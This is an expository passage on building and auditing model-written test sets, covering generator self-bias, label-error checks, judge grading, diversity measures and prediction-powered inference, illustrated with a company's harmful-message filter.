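From each model's 200 texts, researchers selected the 50 that most resembled its other texts and the 50 that least did. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, all three models showed weaker self-bias on the second, more varied set, with Claude's going from −0.21 to +0.05, for example. But when the models scored the translations themselves, Claude's self-bias only went from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. More variety therefore mainly reduces the bias that comes from a model writing the test texts.

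A generator can also bias the test's content by avoiding texts that are hard for it to translate, which makes the test easier. When Gemini had to write a Bemba text together with a reference translation, its error score was 2.7, compared with 8.5 when it wrote only the text. However, removing the reference translations didn't remove self-bias.

### When do Xu and colleagues consider the method safe?

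They consider two uses fairly safe, one of which is having a leading model test much weaker ones. On Bemba, all three judges ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, with large gaps between them. GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen3 somewhat lower (2.56) than the other two judges did (2.34 and 2.29). None of the judges was among the models being compared, so the result supports using a separate generator but doesn't show that a model can fairly test itself.

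The other way to reduce self-bias is to test in high-resource languages, but the evidence for this is less reassuring. In Chinese-to-English translation, ratings averaged between 5.5 and 6.0 out of 6. Self-bias was tiny in absolute terms, but each model gave itself the highest average. Near-perfect scores leave little room for self-bias, but they also make it impossible to tell which model is better.

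Xu and colleagues also had the models write and score ordinary chatbot requests. For Gemini and Claude, self-bias was close to zero in English and Korean but stronger in Bemba. GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in all three languages, so using a common language didn't reduce it.

### An earlier study that found little self-bias

In their 2024 comparison of generated and human-written tests, Maheshwari and colleagues also measured self-bias, using what they call the bias factor. For each test, they subtract the average score of all the models from each model's score. A model's bias factor is this difference on its own test minus its average difference on the other models' tests. A model that is 3 percentage points above average on its own test and 1 point above average on the others has a bias factor of 0.02.

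| Model | Average bias factor over six datasets | Most extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | +0.113 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 | +0.137 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 | −0.074 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.035 | −0.102 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 | +0.058 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.062 | +0.223 |

These averages are calculated from the published values for each dataset. The paper lists an average of −0.095 for Llama 3 70B, but that is the sum of the six values, and their mean is about −0.016.

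In Maheshwari and colleagues' tests, models' bias towards their own data was small on average, at just over one point across the six models. They conclude that smaller models slightly favour their own data and larger ones don't, but their table doesn't support a rule about size. GPT-4o has a higher bias factor than its smaller sibling, and Llama 3 8B did worse on its own data than on other models' data. Only the Mixtral models fit the rule, and the smaller Mixtral model's average would fall to 0.030 without one dataset of tweets and news. Each test had only 200 items, so some of the extreme values may be due to chance.

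This is less than the 4 to 7 points implied by Yuan and colleagues' results, but all three results can be right because the studies differed. A generator asked for a question about air fares only has to write one, so the label is probably right. For a maths problem, it also has to work out the answer, and may get it wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues scored the answers by formula, while the translation study used a judge that could favour its own work. The three translators in that study were also close, so a small bias could change their order.

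### Results from newer models

Several 2026 benchmarks report how models did on items written by their own family (models from the same company), but some of the comparisons are misleading. The simplest compares a model's accuracy on its family's items with its accuracy on the rest, which mixes self-bias with difficulty. On the computer-science questions in *BenchBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that this difference ranged from +2.6 points for GPT models to −9.1 for Claude, and they warn that a family may have written harder questions. Claude's questions were about 3 points harder for the models in general, so difficulty explains roughly a third of its 9.1-point deficit.

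*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) instead compares the generator's family with other families on the same test. The differences were between −0.5 and +2.0 points for GPT, Gemini and Claude models, which the paper takes as evidence against self-bias. But this comparison doesn't account for general ability. A family that normally scores 5 points below the others but scores the same as them on its own test would show a difference of zero despite a self-bias of 5 points. The bias factor avoids both problems by correcting for the difficulty of each test and the general ability of each model.

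Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use online tools, models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family than on the rest. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks from its own family and 46.4% on the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse on its own family's tasks. Without its own family's tasks, GLM-5.1 would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead of it.

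If wrong labels and self-scoring were the only causes, self-bias should disappear when a program can check the answers. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,800 code-completion tasks, fits this prediction. Three generators from different companies each wrote about a third of the tasks, and hidden tests decide whether the completed code works. In a statistical model that controlled for the tested model, the generator, the language and the kind of task, the advantage on tasks from a generator in the tested model's own family was small and not statistically significant. The tested models also ranked in nearly the same order on each generator's tasks, with rank correlations of at least 0.91.

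*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) contains 3,266 wine questions based on facts from official registers, journals and Wikipedia. Five models turned most of these facts into multiple-choice questions but didn't supply the answers, so they had less opportunity to introduce wrong labels. Even so, Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions written by Claude than on the rest, while other companies' models did not score higher on those questions. OpenAI's models showed no difference between their own questions and the rest. Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on their own questions, but those were harder for all the models.

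Khudov attributes the Anthropic result to traces of Claude's style. That is plausible, but the choice of facts or wrong options could have the same effect. The result also isn't consistent across Claude models, since Claude did worse on its own questions in *BenchBench*.

Khudov limited each generator to 21% of the questions, and Claude wrote 19.0%. A 9-point advantage on those questions raises Claude's overall score about 1.7 points above its score on the rest. The effect could have been much larger without the limit, but 1.7 points still matters because the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic finished within about 3 points of one another.

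Some builders limit the generator's influence on the questions. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about human movement in videos, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the generator and one of the tested models. The generator only fills in fixed templates, and the right and wrong options come from existing video annotations. This should leave little room for self-bias, though the templates also limit the variety of the questions.

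When a model has to score free-form answers, the simplest precaution is to have one model write the test and another score the answers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for tests of hiring software, with one model family writing the CVs and another scoring them. For the company's filter, the generator should also come from a different family than the filters the company is comparing.

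## Which checks show whether a model-written set can be trusted?

Suppose the company has asked a language model to write 500 harmful and 500 benign messages. The company should check the labels first, because most of the other checks rely on them.

### Reading a sample from each class

People read 100 randomly chosen messages from each class, in mixed order and without seeing the intended labels, and decide whether each one is harmful. If they disagree with ten of the 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. The effect on the set depends on where the ten errors are:

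| Errors among 100 "harmful" messages | Errors among 100 "benign" messages | Estimated real counts in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 500 harmful, 500 benign |
| 10 | 0 | 450 harmful, 550 benign |
| 0 | 10 | 550 harmful, 450 benign |

In the second case, the interval for the "harmful" class is about 6% to 17%, so between 28 and 87 of its 500 labels could be wrong. The company should read the other 400 "harmful" messages, correct the labels and restate the class counts.

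Errors can be just as lopsided when a model does the labelling. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had a judge model label 7,838 messages that people had already labelled. The judge's labels matched the human ones on 86.4% of the messages, but it labelled 748 non-hateful messages as hateful and only 270 hateful messages as non-hateful. Using the judge's labels would have added about 450 messages to the hateful class.

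Hiding the intended labels matters because people tend to accept suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that, among 410 annotators, those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Models also scored much higher when tested against the resulting labels, and F1 rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a good compromise, which is to show annotators the model's label only after they record their own. The model's labels then helped to find examples that people had overlooked.

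The readers should also record whether a message sounds natural and belongs to the requested kind, such as a veiled threat. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) tested this on 951 messages that GPT-3.5 had written for 24 kinds of hateful and non-hateful speech. The average of three ratings matched the intended label for 91.5% of the messages, but an expert judged that only 83.3% were of the intended kind. Ordinary raters were little help in judging the kind, because their agreement on it was only 0.05, compared with 0.63 for the label, on a version of kappa for several raters.

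An automatic filter then removed 207 of the 951 messages. The share with the right label rose only to 92.7%, so about 180 of the removed messages had been labelled correctly. Some of those were of the wrong kind, but judging by the expert's figures, about 130 of the 207 were of the right kind.

Small samples can also hide differences within a set. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) contains 19,802 model-written messages in four Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers checked 100 per language. On average, 72% met all the criteria, including the right label and natural wording, but this ranged from 61% for Tagalog to 80% for Vietnamese. These two figures have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the samples show that Tagalog did worse but are too small to measure any language precisely.

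How long human checking takes depends on the task. If a message takes half a minute to judge, three people can each check the same 200 messages in about five hours of combined work. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports about 24 minutes per problem for experts in machine learning and finance. At that rate, one expert would need 80 hours for 200 problems. The experts solved a random 10% of the problems, plus a sample of those that at least one of two strong models had got wrong. The second sample should contain more errors for the same effort, but only the random one gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

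### Correct labels on items of little use

A set can pass the label check and still be a poor test. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions for American school standards in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, and kept those that three judge models approved. A former science teacher then reviewed 240 of the questions and found no wrong answers and four questions that didn't match their standard. She saw the proposed answers while reviewing, so she may have missed a few errors, but the error rate is probably low.

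None of the 240 questions had a graph or diagram and none asked for data to be interpreted, although some of the standards require this. The questions were also easy. Going by the published percentages, about 70% of the 2,228 questions in the two benchmarks were "trivial", meaning at least 95% of the tested models' answers were correct. Such questions do little to separate one model from another. Schroeder and colleagues suspect the models know school science well, which is plausible, but without human-written questions for comparison they can't rule out that the generator wrote easy questions.

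### Finding wrong labels from many models' answers

The sample of 200 gives an error rate but doesn't identify the wrong labels among the other 800 messages. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) ranks every item in a benchmark by how suspicious its label is. Stronger models usually match an item's label more often than weaker ones do, so if they match it less often, the label may be wrong.

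Their method describes the probability that a model's answer matches an item's label as

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor, c, is roughly the chance of matching the label by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model would match it. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. The better the second fit is compared with the first, the more suspicious the label is.

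Using answers from 114 models, the method flagged 874 of 19,164 items from seven existing benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. With debatable items excluded, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. A simpler ranking, by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, did nearly as well at 91.5%.

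By these figures, the method still missed a little under half of the faulty items, flagging about 710 and missing about 550. At the same rates, it would flag about 46 of the company's 1,000 messages, 37 of them faulty, and miss another 29 faulty ones.

These accuracy figures also depend on a model, because GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong. If strong models share a mistaken belief, the method can flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 can wrongly agree that it is an error. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but the other models may share its mistakes. The method also flagged six questions from GPQA, a very hard science test whose labels Land and Bikel assume to be correct. They think weak models guess on such questions while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option.

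The company should therefore have people read the flagged messages instead of deleting them all. Deleting all 46 would remove about nine correctly labelled messages that strong models tend to get wrong, which are some of the most useful in the set. Someone should also read any message on which every model disagrees with the label. Land and Bikel had to leave such items out of the calculation because strong and weak models can't be compared when they all give the same answer.

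The method takes little work if many models have already taken the test. Otherwise, the company has to collect the answers itself, and a small panel of models identifies wrong labels less reliably. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious labels were wrong, compared with 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

Some of the errors came from rules that assign labels automatically. One part of RM-Bench, a test for models that judge answers, pairs a GPT-4o answer with a version into which a model has inserted factual errors, and always labels the original as better. In the hardest form of this test, the original is short and the altered answer is long and detailed. The method flagged 32% of these pairs. Labelling a message "harmful" because the generator was asked for a harmful one is the same kind of rule.

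Other methods also miss a large share of the errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs on 373 questions, nine of which experts considered flawed. Each sign flagged two to four of the nine. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that no single method finds every invalid question.

### Grading by a judge

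Once the labels are corrected, a partial-input test can show whether they can be predicted from length or wording alone. The 2024 audit of Anthropic's questions about AI risk proposed four more measures, none of which requires new human labels.

One check was the grade from 1 to 10 that the auditors used to discard weak questions. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was supposed to give a 3 to a question with the wrong answer marked, a 7 to a direct question about the model's preferences, and at least an 8 to a realistic situation that revealed them. Before the auditors discarded the weak questions, the new set averaged 8.1, the same as the original model-written set. Its average then rose to 8.5, but discarding the lowest grades always raises an average.

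The audit gives a reason to doubt these grades. Every question in the two categories with inverted answer keys should have got a 3. If the 16 categories were about equal in size, the other 14 would have needed to average 8.8 for the overall average to reach 8.1. That is higher than the average of the new questions after the weak ones were removed. Unless the auditors had corrected the keys before grading, the judge probably missed many of the inverted keys.

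Judges also differ in how generously they grade. For *SPM-Bench* (2026), a set of microscopy questions, four models graded the correctness of the answers in the same sample of 200 questions. Their average grades ranged from 4.03 out of 5 for GPT-5.5 to 4.81 for Qwen 3.6 Max. The paper presents the grades as strong evidence of near-expert quality, but the grades can't show which judge is right unless people also check a sample.

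Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The LLM Data Auditor*, a survey of ways to check generated data, that grading and filtering by models introduce biases specific to those models. A model judge is still an easy way to find obvious faults, such as a missing question or a refusal that the generator returned instead of an item.

### Limit testing

The auditors also used limit testing, which checks whether a model can reach both extremes of a test. In the power-seeking category, for example, they told GPT-4o mini to give the most power-seeking answer to every question, and then the least. Ideally, the scores would be 100% and 0%. If the model scored only 80% and 30%, some of the questions might be confusing or mislabelled, or might provoke a refusal. Limit testing should also be good at catching an inverted answer key, because the two scores would swap.

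The rewritten questions had a wider range than the originals in most categories but a narrower one in some. The range was especially small for self-awareness questions, where the less self-aware answer often required the model to pose as a human who, for example, loves spicy food. The models didn't do this even when told to.

A narrow range can therefore result from the model or the instruction. Some models refuse to give harmful answers, and weaker ones may not understand the tendency being tested. Automatically optimising the instruction moved the limit by up to 35 points on some categories, which suggests that a plain instruction can make good questions look faulty.

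The auditors recommend limit testing only for tests that measure tendencies. It is of little use for the company's messages, because telling a filter to be as accurate as possible just repeats the ordinary test.

### Measures of spread

The other two measures use embeddings, which builders also use to find near-copies. The normalized volume ratio is the product of the embeddings' ranges in each dimension, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher value means the items are more spread out. Because the ratio uses only the highest and lowest values in each dimension, a few unusual items can raise it considerably.

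Embedding diversity entropy measures how evenly the differences between items are spread over the possible directions. It is

EDE = −(1 / log d) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where d is the number of dimensions and pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies in direction i. The directions are those that a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, would choose. With four dimensions, EDE is 1 if each direction has a quarter of the variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.68.

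The results were mixed. The rewritten questions had a volume ratio 2.9% higher than the originals on average and an EDE 1% lower. Some categories improved and others got worse. Most EDE values were close to 0.65, and the auditors thought many of the differences could be noise. They weren't confident that either measure was good, and noted that the results depend on the embedding model.

Neither measure would change if the company copied every message five times, because the ranges and the shares of variance would stay the same. The company therefore needs a separate search for near-copies. It should also calculate the measures separately for each class, since 500 very similar threats could go unnoticed among 500 varied benign messages.

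Newer measures solve part of this problem. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from each programming problem to its nearest neighbours to estimate how spread out a set is. Copies shorten these distances, and enough of them lower the score. The estimate also depends on the size of the set, so the paper compares samples of equal size and treats only relative differences as meaningful.

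Their second measure, novelty, is how much a new set differs from an existing one. They treat high novelty as good because models are less likely to have memorised the problems. For the company, it could be a warning, because generated threats that are very different from all the real ones may test the filter on cases that will never occur in use.

### Comparison with real messages

None of these checks shows whether the model-written messages are realistic. Testing that requires real messages, and the company already has 50 harmful and 950 benign ones from its own service. It should run the filter on both the real and model-written sets, then compare the true positive rates and true negative rates separately.

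Suppose the filter catches 90% of the generated harmful messages and 80% of the real ones. The 10-point gap has a standard error of almost 6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 200 real harmful messages, the standard error would be about 3 points and the same gap would be convincing. But if only 5% of real messages are harmful, finding 200 would mean reading about 4,000.

Overall accuracy can hide differences between two test sets, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. *GPT-HateCheck* tested a hate-speech detector called HateBERT on its generated messages and on the original *HateCheck* (2020), which people wrote by hand and with templates. Among 13 kinds of hateful message, the generated version was harder for ten and the human-written one for one. Among 11 kinds of non-hateful message, the human-written version was harder for seven and the generated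 one for three. The detector called messages hateful more readily on *HateCheck*, whatever their true label.

A company choosing between filters should also check whether both sets rank them in the same order. This takes more than two or three filters, because the chance of two rankings matching by luck is one in six with three filters and one in 120 with five. The filters' scores also need to differ by more than the noise. On 50 harmful messages, true positive rates of 80% and 84% are only two messages apart, so if two filters that close swap places, it is weak evidence of a problem with the generated set.

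### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A judge can label all 1,000 messages cheaply, but its errors would bias the result. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use a small random sample of human labels to estimate that bias and subtract it. The method is called prediction-powered inference. For accuracy, its formula is

estimate = λ × M + (H − λ × m),

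where M is the filter's accuracy according to the judge on the messages that people haven't labelled. H and m are its accuracy on the human-labelled sample, according to people and to the judge. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how far to rely on the judge.

Suppose people have labelled 200 of the 1,000 messages. The filter is right on about 82% of those 200 according to the people, and 87% according to the judge. It is right on about 88% of the other 800 according to the judge. With λ = 1, the estimate of the filter's accuracy is 88% + (82% − 87%) = 83%.

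If the judge and the people disagree on 18 of the 200 labels, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the human labels alone. Adding the judge's labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 60 human labels would. Boyeau and colleagues measured similar gains. The method improved precision as much as about 50% more human labels would when they compared image classifiers, and as much as 20% to 25% more would when they compared chatbots using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

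If λ stays at 1, a poor judge can make the estimate worse than one based on human labels alone, as happened in one of Boyeau and colleagues' experiments on proteins. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) warns of the same problem. Boyeau and colleagues avoid it by choosing λ from the data, so that it falls towards 0 when the judge's labels are uninformative. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) instead trains a classifier to predict when the judge will agree with people, and uses those predictions to filter the judge's labels. Its judge, GPT-5.2, matched people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time, so even fairly recent judges can need heavy correction.

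The human-labelled messages must be a random sample. If the company added the 46 messages that Land and Bikel's method had flagged, the sample would contain far too many errors and the correction would be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label. It develops a method for rankings where earlier results do influence that choice.

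The human labels also have to be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies how much human checking a judge needs, says it doesn't fully model errors in human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels are needed for a given precision, and argues that expert ratings should remain the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

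All these methods correct labels and leave the messages as they are. If the generator wrote only blunt insults, the company would get a precise estimate of how well the filter catches blunt insults. Boyeau and colleagues say that their data must represent the inputs the model will receive in use. They also offer a version for cases where the mix of inputs differs from the mix in use, but reweighting can't add a kind of threat that the generator never wrote.

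The company could apply the method to real messages instead, which would solve the problem of realism. But if 5% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten harmful ones, too few to correct the true positive rate reliably.

### What a published set should disclose

The data statement for *HateCheck* is a good model. It explains why the set exists, who wrote and reviewed the 3,901 items, that five annotators labelled each one, and that the writing took place between 23 November and 13 December 2020. A model-written set needs some additional details:

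- the exact version of each generator, the dates, the prompts and the seed examples
- the number of items requested, refused, removed and kept in each class
- the size of the label sample, the errors found in each class and whether the checkers could see the intended labels
- the class counts after correction
- which items a model wrote and which came from people
- the accuracy of a partial-input test, with the majority-class baseline next to it
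- results on real or human-written items for each class, including how many there were
- the models that filtered, labelled or scored the items, and whether any of them is also a tested model

The exact model version matters because companies withdraw old models. *GPT-HateCheck* used a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI planned to replace in June 2024, four months after the paper appeared. Without the saved prompts and outputs, nobody could have reconstructed how the test set was made.

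Builders should also publish each tested model's answer to every item, not only the totals. Other researchers can then compare models item by item and repeat Land and Bikel's search for wrong labels as they test stronger models.
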